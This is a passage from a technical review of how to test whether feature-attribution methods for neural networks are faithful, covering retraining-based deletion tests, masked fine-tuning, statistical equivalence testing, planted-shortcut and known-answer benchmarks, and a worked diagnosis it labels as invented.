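Hooker and colleagues concede that only the architecture stays the same after retraining. But they argue that if accuracy drops, especially compared with random removal, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too.

This defence can be made more precise. Let $a$ be the explained model's accuracy on clean test data, $b$ its accuracy on the altered test data without retraining, and $r$ the retrained model's accuracy on the altered data. The two models share an architecture, so retraining could in principle have arrived at the explained model's weights. If training works well, the retrained model should do at least as well on the altered data, so $r \ge b$ and

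$$a - b \;\ge\; a - r.$$

If accuracy drops after retraining, the explained model's accuracy must drop at least as much with the same pixels removed. If the explained model had ignored those pixels, it would have kept its accuracy, and the retrained model could have matched that accuracy.

So a drop in accuracy means that the explained model used some of the removed pixels. This is unsurprising when 90% of an image is gone, and it doesn't show that the highest-ranked pixels were the ones the model used. The objection is much more serious when accuracy is unchanged. If $r$ is close to $a$, then $b$ can lie anywhere between zero and $a$, so the explained model may have depended heavily on the removed pixels or not at all.

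*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* accepts the objection as a limitation, since its recursive test evaluates an architecture and not a specific trained model. Its confidence intervals are too narrow to indicate what to expect of a single model, although the paper says they do. They are intervals for the average score, so they shrink as runs are added, even though individual models still differ as much. With five runs and normally distributed scores, the interval for one further model is $\sqrt 6 \approx 2.4$ times as wide. With RoBERTa on the third bAbI task, the gradient scored 34.0%, with an interval from 18.9% to 48.6%. For a single model the range would be roughly −3% to 70%, which includes scores worse than random masking.

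An answer about averages is good enough for someone choosing a default attribution method for RoBERTa, but not for a hospital that wants to know why its own model flagged a patient.

### Retraining only the final layer

Cai and colleagues keep as much of the explained model as they can. Their mildest change is to fine-tune all of its weights, starting from their trained values instead of random ones. In KAFT-C (keep and fine-tune, classification head), they go further and retrain only the final layer:

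1. Compute attributions for 10% of the training images and for the test images.
2. In each image, keep the highest-scoring share of the pixels and overwrite the rest.
3. Freeze the hidden layers of the explained model and train its final layer on the altered images for ten epochs (passes through the data).
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images.

The companion test, |RAFT-C|, instead removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores, which deals with the sign problem. The bars in the name stand for absolute value.

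Cai and colleagues say their method is 100 times faster than full retraining because it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs. In their experiments, the epochs fell from 30 to 10 on MNIST, from 80 to 10 on CIFAR-10 and from 300 to 10 on STL-10. Measured only by the number of images processed in training, the speed-ups were therefore about 30, 80 and 300 times.

If the hidden layers are frozen, a new final layer can only reweight the features they already detect, so it can't use a substitute feature that they ignore. Reweighting still gives the new layer a lot of freedom, though. KAFT-C amounts to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a known problem with probes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which is that they reveal whether information is present in the hidden layers,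 not whether the model uses it. Probes have even recovered information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings.

| Dataset | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | KAFT-C | 32.87 | 59.15 | 74.22 | 96.47 |
| | \|RAFT-C\| | 32.87 | 22.07 | 23.05 | 11.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | KAFT-C | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |
| | \|RAFT-C\| | 19.12 | 20.04 | 20.30 | 19.65 |
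| STL-10 | KAFT-C | 15.30 | 19.23 | 19.59 | 36.26 |
| | \|RAFT-C\| | 15.30 | 13.20 | 14.50 | 13.16 |

*Accuracy in per cent with 90% of the pixels removed and only the final layer retrained, mean of five runs, from* Cai and colleagues*. Higher is better under KAFT-C, lower under |RAFT-C|.*

IG comes first under KAFT-C on all three datasets, as it did under full retraining. The |RAFT-C| rows are much less informative. On CIFAR-10 all three methods do slightly worse than random removal, and on STL-10 IG and the gradient are tied. Guessing would give 10% on either dataset, so random removal has left hardly any accuracy for a good ranking to destroy. (Smaller removal shares leave more room. Over the whole range from 10% to 90%, Cai and colleagues report that only IG stays clearly on the right side of random in both tests on every dataset.)

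The 11.35% accuracy for IG on MNIST is close to automatic, though it looks like a strong result. It equals the share of 1s in the test set and didn't vary between runs, so the final layer evidently predicted 1 for every image. If the baseline is black, only the strokes of a digit can get nonzero IG scores, so removing the 90% of pixels with the highest absolute scores erases the digit completely.

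On the random baselines, retraining only the final layer gives much lower accuracy than retraining the whole network. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, full retraining gave 78.62% on MNIST, and retraining the final layer gave 32.87%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 scores 0.5% on such images with no retraining, 12.98% with a new final layer and 63.53% with full retraining. The figures come from two different experiments, so the comparison is rough. The frozen hidden layers never learned to process images with so many missing pixels, and a new final layer makes up for only a small part of that. Head-only retraining therefore has some of the deletion test's original problem, because a low score can still mean that the network handles the altered images poorly.

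### A model that already knows about masks

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* takes the opposite approach and does the extra training before computing any attributions. Madsen and colleagues want to test the same model that they deploy, and they want the test to work for a single prediction. When they fine-tune RoBERTa, they leave half of each training batch intact and randomly mask the other half, at rates from 0% to 100% of the tokens. They use both the original validation data and a masked copy to decide when to stop training.

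EVAL-X also relies on random removals, but its evaluator is a separate network, whereas here the model being explained does the evaluating itself.

Accuracy on ordinary text did not get worse on any of the 16 datasets, though training took up to about twice as many epochs. Training on masked examples alone reduced it. On the second and third bAbI tasks, some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to converge properly, up to three out of five.

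A simple check supports the claim that the model now handles masked input. When every token is masked, only the length of the text remains, and a model that does so should be at least as accurate as always guessing the most common class. RoBERTa did worse than this baseline after ordinary fine-tuning but matched it after masked fine-tuning.

Random masks differ from masks that an attribution method chooses, however, so Madsen and colleagues also test each method's masks statistically:

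1. Run randomly masked validation examples through the model and record how its internal values are distributed.
2. Run the test examples through it, masked according to the attribution, and compute how unusual each internal value is.
3. Combine these results into a single p-value for the whole test set. A value below 5% flags the masked texts as unfamiliar.

Only masked fine-tuning passed the test consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar to the model, because the test assumes they are and looks for evidence against it. The test also seems to have raised some false alarms. For instance, it flagged fully masked bAbI stories that the model handled well, perhaps because so few validation examples were almost completely masked.

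| Attribution method | SST-2, Recursive ROAR | SST-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.1 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 96.3 |
| Gradient × Input, absolute | 18.6 | 23.5 | 48.1 | 92.0 |
| IG, absolute | 32.9 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 98.3 |
| IG, signed | – | 105.6 | – | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | – | 171.3 | – | 136.0 |
| Beam search | – | 187.3 | – | 139.2 |

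*RACU scores in per cent for RoBERTa-base, from* Madsen and colleagues*. Higher is better.*

Every method that appears in both tests scores higher without retraining. This may be partly because there is no leakage from retraining, but the methods also explain different models in the two tests, and Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect. The two best methods on SST-2 have a built-in advantage. Leave-one-out scores a token by masking it, as the test does, and beam search looks for the masking order that gives the best test result.

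Scores above 100% arise because RACU uses performance on fully masked text as the worst possible performance. A signed ranking masks the evidence for the correct label and leaves the evidence against it, so a fixed model confidently gives the wrong answer and performs even worse than on fully masked text. Under ROAR, the remaining evidence helps the retrained model, so the sign problem comes largely from retraining. On SST-2, signed IG scores 105.6% and absolute IG 45.3%.

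In the table, Madsen and colleagues list the old Recursive ROAR scores next to the absolute versions of IG and Gradient × Input, which suggests that the old test already ignored signs. If so, signs can't explain why IG did badly with the LSTM on SNLI.

### One fine-tuned copy for every method

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of an existing model on inputs with up to 10% of the elements removed at random, then use that copy to test every attribution method. The training masks don't depend on any attribution, so the copy can't learn a method's pattern of removal.

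They also limit how much the test removes. Suppose an input has $n$ elements and the tester wants to know whether the top $s$ matter. An ordinary deletion test removes all $s$. F-Fidelity removes a random selection of them,

$$\min(0.5\,s,\; 0.1\,n),$$

and averages the loss of accuracy over 50 such selections. In a 32 × 32 image with 1,024 pixels, half of the picture is 512 pixels. The test would remove 256 of these without the limit, but with it removes only 102. A companion score removes elements from outside the top $s$ in the same way.

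The copy has then been trained with similar amounts removed, but perhaps not in the same arrangement. If a smooth map marks one region covering a fifth of the image, the test removes half the pixels in that region and none elsewhere, whereas in training the gaps were spread thinly over the whole image. The test is also less sensitive because it leaves at least half of the top-ranked elements in place, and half the pixels of a dog may be enough to recognise it.

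Zheng and colleagues test whether the scores can be trusted by mixing increasing amounts of noise into a reasonable attribution map. This gives six maps whose correct order is known if the original map was any good.

| Maps with added noise | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | Partial deletion, original model | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
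| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Rank correlation with the correct order when the test removes top-ranked pixels, for a small ResNet, from* Zheng and colleagues*, with signs reversed so that 1 is a perfect result.*

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranks the maps in almost exactly the wrong order, with the noisiest first. Noise scatters the deleted pixels, which makes them easier to fill in. That should have lowered the noisy maps' rank, so it can't explain the result. Zheng and colleagues blame leakage of class information through the mask's shape, and possibly poor convergence. Leakage would fit, because noise obscures that information.

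The fourth column matters most here because it uses the same partial removal as F-Fidelity but queries the original model, without fine-tuning. It does just as well in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement over ordinary deletion on images seems to come from removing less, which requires no change to the model. On images, fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. It also helped on one of the time-series datasets. On text, even ordinary deletion recovered the order almost perfectly.

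F-Fidelity is faster than ROAR mainly because it can reuse the same copy of the model for every attribution method. For two methods on Tiny ImageNet, F-Fidelity took 4,026 seconds and ROAR took 7,378. At the same rates, ten methods would take a little over two hours with F-Fidelity and about ten with ROAR.

"Fine-tuning" understates how much more training the copy gets, though. The ResNet originally trained for 100 epochs, then for another 100 with masks at the same settings, so its weights could change a lot.

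| Model | Version | Nothing removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Original | 73.23 | 56.70 | 41.81 |
| | Fine-tuned | 73.10 | 73.12 | 72.97 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Original | 50.25 | 46.19 | 39.87 |
| | Fine-tuned | 46.91 | 47.05 | 47.30 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | Original | 82.45 | 80.28 | 79.82 |
| | Fine-tuned | 82.68 | 80.16 | 79.24 |

*Accuracy in per cent with elements removed at random, from* Zheng and colleagues*.*

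The ResNet's accuracy on complete images hardly changes, but two classifiers that are each right 73% of the time could still disagree on as many as 54% of the images. Zheng and colleagues therefore also measured how often the fine-tuned copy and the original made the same prediction. They report high agreement on complete images, but less agreement the more they masked during fine-tuning, so they settled on 10%. They also compared Grad-CAM maps for a few pictures before and after fine-tuning and found them similar. This suggests that fine-tuning didn't change the model greatly, but the comparison relies on the kind of map that the test is supposed to judge.

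### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, in their paper of August 2026, build the need for familiar inputs into the definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions, such as masking certain words, and it must meet two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict what each intervention does to the output. If the scores imply a change of $\hat\Delta$ and the intervention produces a change of $\Delta$, then

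$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. The second, validity, requires that the model's training covered interventions of this kind.

By this definition, an ordinary deletion test lacks validity because the model never learned what a grey patch means. ROAR's retraining makes the altered inputs familiar to the retrained model, but ROAR doesn't test agreement, which concerns the explained model, because it never tries the interventions on that model.

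Once a model can handle masks, both conditions are easy to meet for single words, because the paper defines each word's score as the change in output when a mask replaces it. They are harder to meet for groups of words. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a film review contains "great" or "liked", and 0 otherwise. In a review with both words, masking either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Adding the scores predicts no change when both are masked, but the output falls from 1 to 0. An attribution can therefore be faithful for single deletions but not for the large deletions that removal tests use. Anyone who claims faithfulness under this definition should say which interventions they mean.

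Validity is also less clear-cut than the definition suggests. There are 4,845 ways to mask four words of a twenty-word sentence, and training covers very few of them for any given sentence. The model may not treat unseen combinations as familiar, so it is useful to test this with a check like the one for masked fine-tuning.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues credit masked fine-tuning with making masks valid. They extend the idea to pretraining because they expect weaker guarantees if a model is trained with masks only at the end. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked text from the start. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times more compute. This suggests that the approach doesn't severely harm performance, though the difference in compute makes the exact loss hard to judge. The approach doesn't help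 with models already trained in the usual way.

### Changing the model or confusing it

Training with random masks can teach a model to use features it previously ignored. In the example with two identical features, the original model uses only feature 1, but if further training sometimes hides feature 1, the model will learn to use feature 2 instead. If an attribution then correctly identifies feature 1 as the one the original model used, F-Fidelity deletes it, the fine-tuned copy switches to feature 2, and accuracy stays the same. This is the same redundancy problem as before, even though the model was not retrained on data with the attributed features removed. Masking only 10% in training doesn't prevent it, since the copy can learn to use feature 2 even if feature 1 is hidden only occasionally.

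Masked fine-tuning avoids this mismatch because the attribution and the accuracy both come from the final model. But that model relies on both features, and a faithful attribution will show that reliance. This is not a problem for a developer who can choose which model to deploy, and a model that can do without any one feature may even be preferable. However, an auditor who has to explain a model already in use would be describing a different model.

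Leaving the weights alone avoids these changes, but how well it works depends on how the model reacts to missing input. Zheng and colleagues suggest checking this by removing a few elements at random before choosing a test. The LSTM on SST-2 loses less than three points when a tenth of the words are missing, so there is little reason to alter it, and they recommend the simpler deletion tests in such cases. The ResNet on CIFAR-100 loses 31 points, enough to hide most differences between attribution methods. For a model like that, partial deletion is worth trying before fine-tuning, since it reduced the problem in most of their image experiments and did not change the model being explained.

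## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Each explanation for a flat result predicts different results in further experiments. In the table, "flat" means that accuracy falls no further than under random removal. Each column assumes that only one explanation is true.

| Experiment | Wrong scores | Redundancy | Sign | Leakage | Recovery by the retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
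| Recursive removal | Flat | Falls | May fall | Unclear | Falls late |
| Ranking by absolute score | Flat | Flat | Falls | Mostly flat | Flat |
| Keeping the top features | Like random | Above random | Above random | Above random | Slightly above random |
| Classifier trained on masks alone | – | – | – | Well above chance | – |
| Baseline of maps shuffled among images | Same accuracy | Same or slightly lower | Same or higher | Higher | Same accuracy |
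| Retraining only the final layer | Flat | Falls | Flat | Unclear | Falls |
| Crossed architectures | Flat wherever these maps are used | Often flat everywhere | Flat wherever these maps are used | Flat wherever these maps are used | Flat wherever this architecture is retrained |

*Expected results for the network that gave the flat result. In the shuffled-map row, the entries compare accuracy under the correct maps with accuracy under the shuffled ones. A dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction.*

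Recursive removal, which recomputes the scores after each slice is removed, is the usual test for redundancy. However, a fall in accuracy doesn't prove redundancy, because recursion can also correct the sign problem. Once the next model relies on the features that signed removal left behind, a faithful method gives them high positive scores, and the following round removes them. A fall therefore rules out only the explanation that the method fails on all networks of this kind. Flat accuracy doesn't rule out redundancy if the slices are coarse.

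Ranking features by absolute score separates the two explanations. If accuracy now falls, strongly negative features were maintaining it. If accuracy still doesn't change, sign is not the whole explanation.

Retraining on only the top-ranked features is most informative when accuracy is poor. Redundancy gives a network alternatives to the important features but doesn't make those features less useful, so it is a poor explanation if the top tenth of a ranking supports no better accuracy than a random tenth. The comparison should use shuffled maps as well as scattered pixels, because a compact patch can be less useful than scattered pixels even if it lies in the right place. If the top features do support better accuracy, leakage could still be the reason.

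If accuracy falls when only the final layer is retrained but not when the whole network is, the fully retrained network probably learned to use information that the explained model did not use. The same test must be repeated with inputs removed at random, because frozen layers perform poorly when any parts of the input are removed.

### A classifier that sees only the mask

An experimenter can measure leakage through the positions of removed features by training a new network on only the black-and-white masks, with the original labels, and testing it on the masks of the test images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Rong and colleagues, such a network reached almost 80% accuracy.

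Accuracy near chance rules out a large leak through positions alone. High accuracy shows only that the retrained network could have used the mask. Swapping masks at test time would help settle whether it did. The experimenter gives the retrained network cat pictures with masks computed for dog pictures, and compares its predictions with those for cat pictures with masks from other cat pictures. If it predicts "dog" more often with the dog masks, it is using the masks.

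A mask-only classifier can also miss a leak. If every film review loses the same number of words, the positions of the gaps may carry no information about the class, even though a word that survives in only one class reveals it. One precaution is to compute the scores for the predicted class instead of the true class, as Song and colleagues did in their ROAR runs, though the mask can still reveal the model's prediction.

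### Explaining one architecture and retraining another

In an ordinary ROAR test, the same architecture produces the maps and learns from the altered data. When the result is flat, either role could be responsible. A crossed design separates them:

1. Train one network of architecture A and one of architecture B on the same data.
2. Compute maps for both networks with the same attribution method.
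3. Make two altered datasets, one from A's maps and one from B's.
4. Train new networks of both architectures on each altered dataset, and on data with random removals.
5. Compare each result with random removal for the same retrained architecture.

Suppose accuracy stays flat when A is retrained on data altered with A's maps, but falls when B is retrained on data altered with B's maps. Retraining A with B's maps, and B with A's, would then indicate where the problem lies.

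| A's maps, B retrained | B's maps, A retrained | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Falls | The problem follows A's maps. The method may have failed on A, or A relies on features that both architectures can replace. |
| Falls | Flat | The problem follows A as the retrained network. It recovers too well, or it can't use the removed features. |
| Falls | Falls | A's maps mark features that B needs and A can do without. |
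| Flat | Flat | The networks may rely on different features, or there may be two problems at once. |

Jain and colleagues made a related comparison without retraining when they tested each network with explanations from the other architecture.

The XOR example shows why the off-diagonal results need careful interpretation. In that example, logistic regression uses only feature 3, and the small neural network uses features 1 and 2 together. The table gives the accuracy after removing the single highest-ranked feature, assuming both attributions are faithful.

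| Feature removed | Logistic regression retrained | Neural network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Top feature for logistic regression (3) | 50 | 100 |
| Top feature for the neural network (1) | 75 | 75 |
| One at random | 66.7 | 83.3 |

*Calculated accuracy in per cent, assuming unlimited data.*

Removing the features chosen by each attribution lowers accuracy more than random removal on its own architecture, but less on the other. Anyone who tested the logistic regression's attribution only by retraining neural networks would wrongly reject it. A crossed result is therefore strongest when maps from B lower the accuracy of both architectures, because this shows that both networks depend on some of the same features.

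### Showing that accuracy did not fall

All of these comparisons depend on calling some results flat, and a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't justify that. Suppose an experimenter trains five networks per condition, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$0.5\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15} \approx 0.316 \text{ points}.$$

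Ten networks and two estimated averages leave eight degrees of freedom, so the 95% multiplier is 2.306. The interval is the observed difference plus or minus $2.306 \times 0.316 \approx 0.73$ points. If the true fall is half a point, an ordinary significance test on five runs per condition will miss it about seven times in ten.

For an equivalence test, the experimenter chooses a margin $\delta$ before the experiment, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least $\delta$ in either direction. The test consists of two one-sided tests, one against a difference of $+\delta$ or more and the other against a difference of $-\delta$ or less. At the 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

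The multiplier for a 90% interval is 1.860, so five runs per condition give an interval of plus or minus 0.59 points. With a margin of one point, the experimenter can claim equivalence if the observed difference is below 0.41 points, which will happen nearly four times in five if there is no true difference. With a margin of half a point, the experimenter can't show equivalence with five runs even if the averages are identical, because the interval is too wide. The experimenter would need about 18 runs per condition for an 80% chance of showing it.

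If the experimenter only needs to rule out a fall in accuracy, one of the two tests is enough. Higher accuracy than expected after retraining then doesn't count against the claim that accuracy did not fall.

The margin should depend on how much a good ranking can lower accuracy. A one-point difference is small if another attribution method lowers accuracy by 13 points on the same network, but it is most of the available range if the best known ranking lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. The experimenter also has to say whether the comparison is with the original accuracy or with random removal.

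The choice of test images adds error beyond the variation between training runs. If one network is right and the other wrong on 10% of 10,000 test images, this choice alone gives the difference in their accuracy a standard error of about 0.32 points. Comparing gaps across architectures adds more noise. With five runs in each of four conditions, the 95% interval for the difference between two gaps is about plus or minus 0.95 points. Running seven independent tests at the 5% level gives a 30% chance of at least one false positive when there is no real effect.

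### Shortcuts planted in text

Even a well-measured flat result doesn't show whether the maps are right. A known-answer control tests that directly, by giving the network a feature that it has to use and checking whether the attribution method finds it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this for text classifiers. They took three datasets (film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity) and added new examples, which made each dataset 20% larger. In the new examples, invented tokens determined the label according to one of three rules:

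- A single token gives the label.
- A token gives the label only if a certain other token is also present.
- Two tokens give the label by their order.

For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither token was informative on its own.

Test accuracy then showed that the networks used the shortcut. Networks trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on test examples that all contained a shortcut, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The rest of the text therefore could not replace the shortcut, so redundancy cannot explain why an attribution method misses it. Accuracy on ordinary test data dropped by 0.6 points or less on average, so the networks still did their normal task.

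| Attribution method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of the vector) | 61 | 98 |
| Gradient × Input | 82 | 44 |
| IG, zero baseline | 88 | 44 |
| IG, baseline of unknown-word or mask tokens | 84 | 66 |
| LIME | 85 | 83 |

*Share of the shortcut tokens, in per cent, that each method ranked at the very top, averaged over three datasets and three shortcuts. Calculated from the results of Bastings and colleagues, with 1,000 steps for IG and 3,000 perturbations for LIME.*

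The plain gradient finds almost every shortcut token on BERT, a pretrained transformer similar to RoBERTa, but often only one of the two on the LSTM, where Gradient × Input does much better. The datasets and shortcuts are the same, so this is direct evidence that a method can suit one architecture and not another. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. All their results come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

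The settings also matter. With a zero baseline, IG did no better on BERT than Gradient × Input, and increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made no difference. Changing the baseline to the mask token raised IG's average from 44% to 66%. Someone who had tried only the zero baseline might have blamed the architecture for a poor result that was largely due to the baseline. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting such settings with every attribution, because they cause many disagreements between methods.

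### Images with known answers

For images, Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built a test called DiFull. They arranged four ImageNet pictures in a 2 × 2 grid and passed each through the convolutional layers separately. Each picture had its own classification head, so the other three could not influence its score. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive part of the score for pixel $p$, the result for the picture in cell $i$ is

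$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)}.$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads attribution evenly scores ¼. Rao and colleagues put two pictures of the same class in opposite corners to detect methods that highlight anything typical of the class, whether or not the network used it.

The gradient for a disconnected picture is zero, so the gradient methods were bound to score almost perfectly on both VGG11 and ResNet-18, which are convolutional networks. Grad-CAM failed because it averages gradients over the whole grid. It highlighted both pictures of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. DiFull can prove that a method assigns importance to something irrelevant, but it can't test whether the scores within the correct picture are right.

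A related experiment by Rao and colleagues comes closer to isolating an architectural cause. They blurred the maps from Gradient × Input and measured how well these located the right picture in an ordinary grid, where all four pictures can affect the output. Blurring helped a lot on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Unlike VGG11, ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, which recentres the signals between layers and so scrambles their signs. When Rao and colleagues added batch normalization to VGG11, blurring no longer helped there either. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison with ResNet-18, which differs from VGG11 in many ways, because only one component changed. But the ordinary grid has no guaranteed correct answer, so the experiment shows what affects localisation, not necessarily what affects faithfulness.

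Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, instead used computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The experimenter can render the same bird without its beak and measure how much the network's output for that species changes. Half of the training images were missing a random number of parts, so the network had already been trained on incomplete birds.

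They added up the attribution scores within each part, ranked the parts by total score, and compared that ranking with the ranking by measured change. They also tested whether a map for another species highlights the parts that species shares with the bird in the picture.

| Attribution method | Part order, VGG16 | Part order, ResNet-50 | Part order, ViT-B/16 | Right species, VGG16 | Right species, ResNet-50 | Right species, ViT-B/16 |
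|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 92 | 98 | 91 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 69 | 80 | 67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 93 | 78 | 48 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 83 | 61 | 75 |

*Part order is the average rank correlation with the measured effects, converted from the scores of Hesse and colleagues. Right species is the percentage of comparisons in which the map highlighted the correct parts, with 50% expected from guessing. RISE scores pixels by hiding random regions and recording the output.*

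On the vision transformer, Grad-CAM ranks the parts reasonably but can't identify which species they support. A single faithfulness score would not show this difference.

On ResNet-50, all four methods order the parts poorly, which suggests that the cause is the network or the test. Perhaps ResNet-50 can recognise most birds without any one part, so the measured changes are small and their order is mostly noise. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one part at a time assumes the parts act separately. When they retrained the networks, IG's score for part order changed by the equivalent of up to 0.06 in rank correlation, so its slightly higher score on VGG16 than on the transformer is within the noise.

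### Newer known-answer tests

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends FunnyBirds to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. The time series trace the distance from the centre of a bird's silhouette to its outline. The framework defines the correct answer by what the trained model does, not by how the data were generated. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that artificial data provide trustworthy answers only when paired with handcrafted models, because several equally accurate models can use different features.

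The extension doesn't help much with questions about architecture, because it tests only one model for each kind of data. For tables, it also defines importance narrowly, as the change in output when a feature's value, which ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, drops by one step. This is nearly the gradient, so a feature that raised the output to a plateau would get an importance of about zero, which is the error IG was designed to avoid.

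Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, train a network to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern appears in an otherwise natural image. They then replace the highest-scoring pixels in an image containing the trigger with the same pixels from the clean image. If the attribution map has found the trigger, this should undo the trigger's effect. The method avoids grey patches and is easy to apply to different architectures. But planting the trigger requires retraining the network, so the method can't show that a map of the original network was right.

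A control can also show whether a poor score is due to the attribution method or to an insensitive test. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) faced this problem with features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. Several attribution methods agreed well with one another but poorly with the measured effects of changing those features, so agreement between methods can't replace an experiment.

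One experiment used pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit, which either added a clause expressing a sentiment or deleted the one word that did. The model's output moved in the expected direction for 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions, so the measurement worked about equally well for both. The attributions ranked a feature that the edit had changed above one that it had not 79% of the time for insertions but 52% for deletions, where guessing gives 50%. The attributions are therefore the more likely cause of the poor result for deletions. A control that only adds a feature could have missed this problem.

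### Do planted features resemble natural ones?

Success on a planted feature is weak evidence of success on natural ones. Planted features are usually strong, compact and impossible to replace, whereas the evidence in a photograph is spread over many overlapping features. Success doesn't carry over reliably from one planted feature to another either. On the LSTM, Gradient × Input found all the single-token shortcuts in the IMDB reviews, but only 35% of the tokens when the shortcut needed a second token for context.

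IG's results on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 show how large the gap can be. IG picked out the right species' parts 91% of the time on FunnyBirds, but barely beat chance on natural photographs in the Pointing Game run by Nishankar and colleagues. The networks and images differed, but the tests also use attribution scores at different levels of detail. FunnyBirds adds up the scores within each part, which cancels much of the noise, whereas the Pointing Game uses only one pixel. ROAR also ranks individual pixels, so a method could pass the FunnyBirds test and still produce a flat ROAR result because its pixel scores are noisy.

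FunnyBirds also trained its networks on birds with missing parts. Unlike ordinary training on photographs, this encourages the networks to use every part.

Failure on a planted feature is more informative, because it shows the method can miss something the network clearly uses. But the method may also fail because a very strong shortcut pushes the predicted probability close to 1, where its gradient almost vanishes. On BERT with the mask-token baseline, IG found 71% of the single-token shortcuts in SST-2 when applied to the raw output and 48% when applied to the probability. The planted feature should therefore be about as strong as the natural ones, and the experimenter should repeat the test with weaker and more scattered versions. Hesse and colleagues think their findings carry over well to real data, but still recommend running tests on natural images alongside theirs.

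### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A team uses IG with a black baseline to explain two ten-class image classifiers, a convolutional network C and a transformer T. They remove 30% of the pixels and train five networks per condition, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.5 points. On C, random removal lowers accuracy from 90.0% to 84.0%, and removal by IG lowers it to 76.0%. On T, random removal lowers accuracy from 92.0% to 87.0%, and removal by IG lowers it to 87.2%.

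Before the experiment, the team decided that a difference of less than two points from random removal would be too small to matter. Two points is a quarter of IG's eight-point advantage on C. On T, the difference is 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.8. The whole interval is well within the two-point margin, so IG is equivalent to random removal on T, and the flat result needs an explanation.

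The team then runs the tests in order of cost.

| Test on T | Extra training | Invented result | What it supports | What the opposite result would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check IG's settings | None | Scores add up to the change in output, and a grey baseline gives a similar ranking | The settings aren't to blame | Too few steps or a poor baseline, so fix it and start again |
| Check the spacing of the masks | None | 41% of neighbouring pairs are split, against 42% by chance | The random baseline is fair | The baseline needs masks of a similar shape |
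| Retrain only the final layer | Short runs | IG matches random, and smoothed IG is 9 points lower | The test can detect a good ranking, and ignored substitutes are unlikely | A fall for plain IG would suggest substitutes or recovery |
| Plant a faint patch | Fine-tune C and T | IG's top pixels cover 88% of the patch on C and 21% on T | IG fails on T even with a known answer | IG can work on T, so redundancy and sign become more likely |
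| Train on masks alone | 1 run | 13%, against 10% for guessing | Little leakage through positions | Leakage, so hide the holes and repeat |
| Rank by absolute score | 5 runs | 86.8% | Sign isn't the main cause | The sign problem |
| Cross the architectures | 10 runs | The flat result follows T's maps | The maps are the problem, or they mark features that both can replace | T recovers too well when retrained |
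| Remove recursively in three slices | 15 runs | 86.5% | Redundancy is unlikely | Redundancy, so T's original maps may be right |

The crossed design gives these results:

| Pixels removed by | C retrained | T retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.0 | 87.0 |
| IG maps of C | 76.0 | 79.5 |
| IG maps of T | 83.8 | 87.2 |

*Invented accuracy in per cent after removing 30% of the pixels.*

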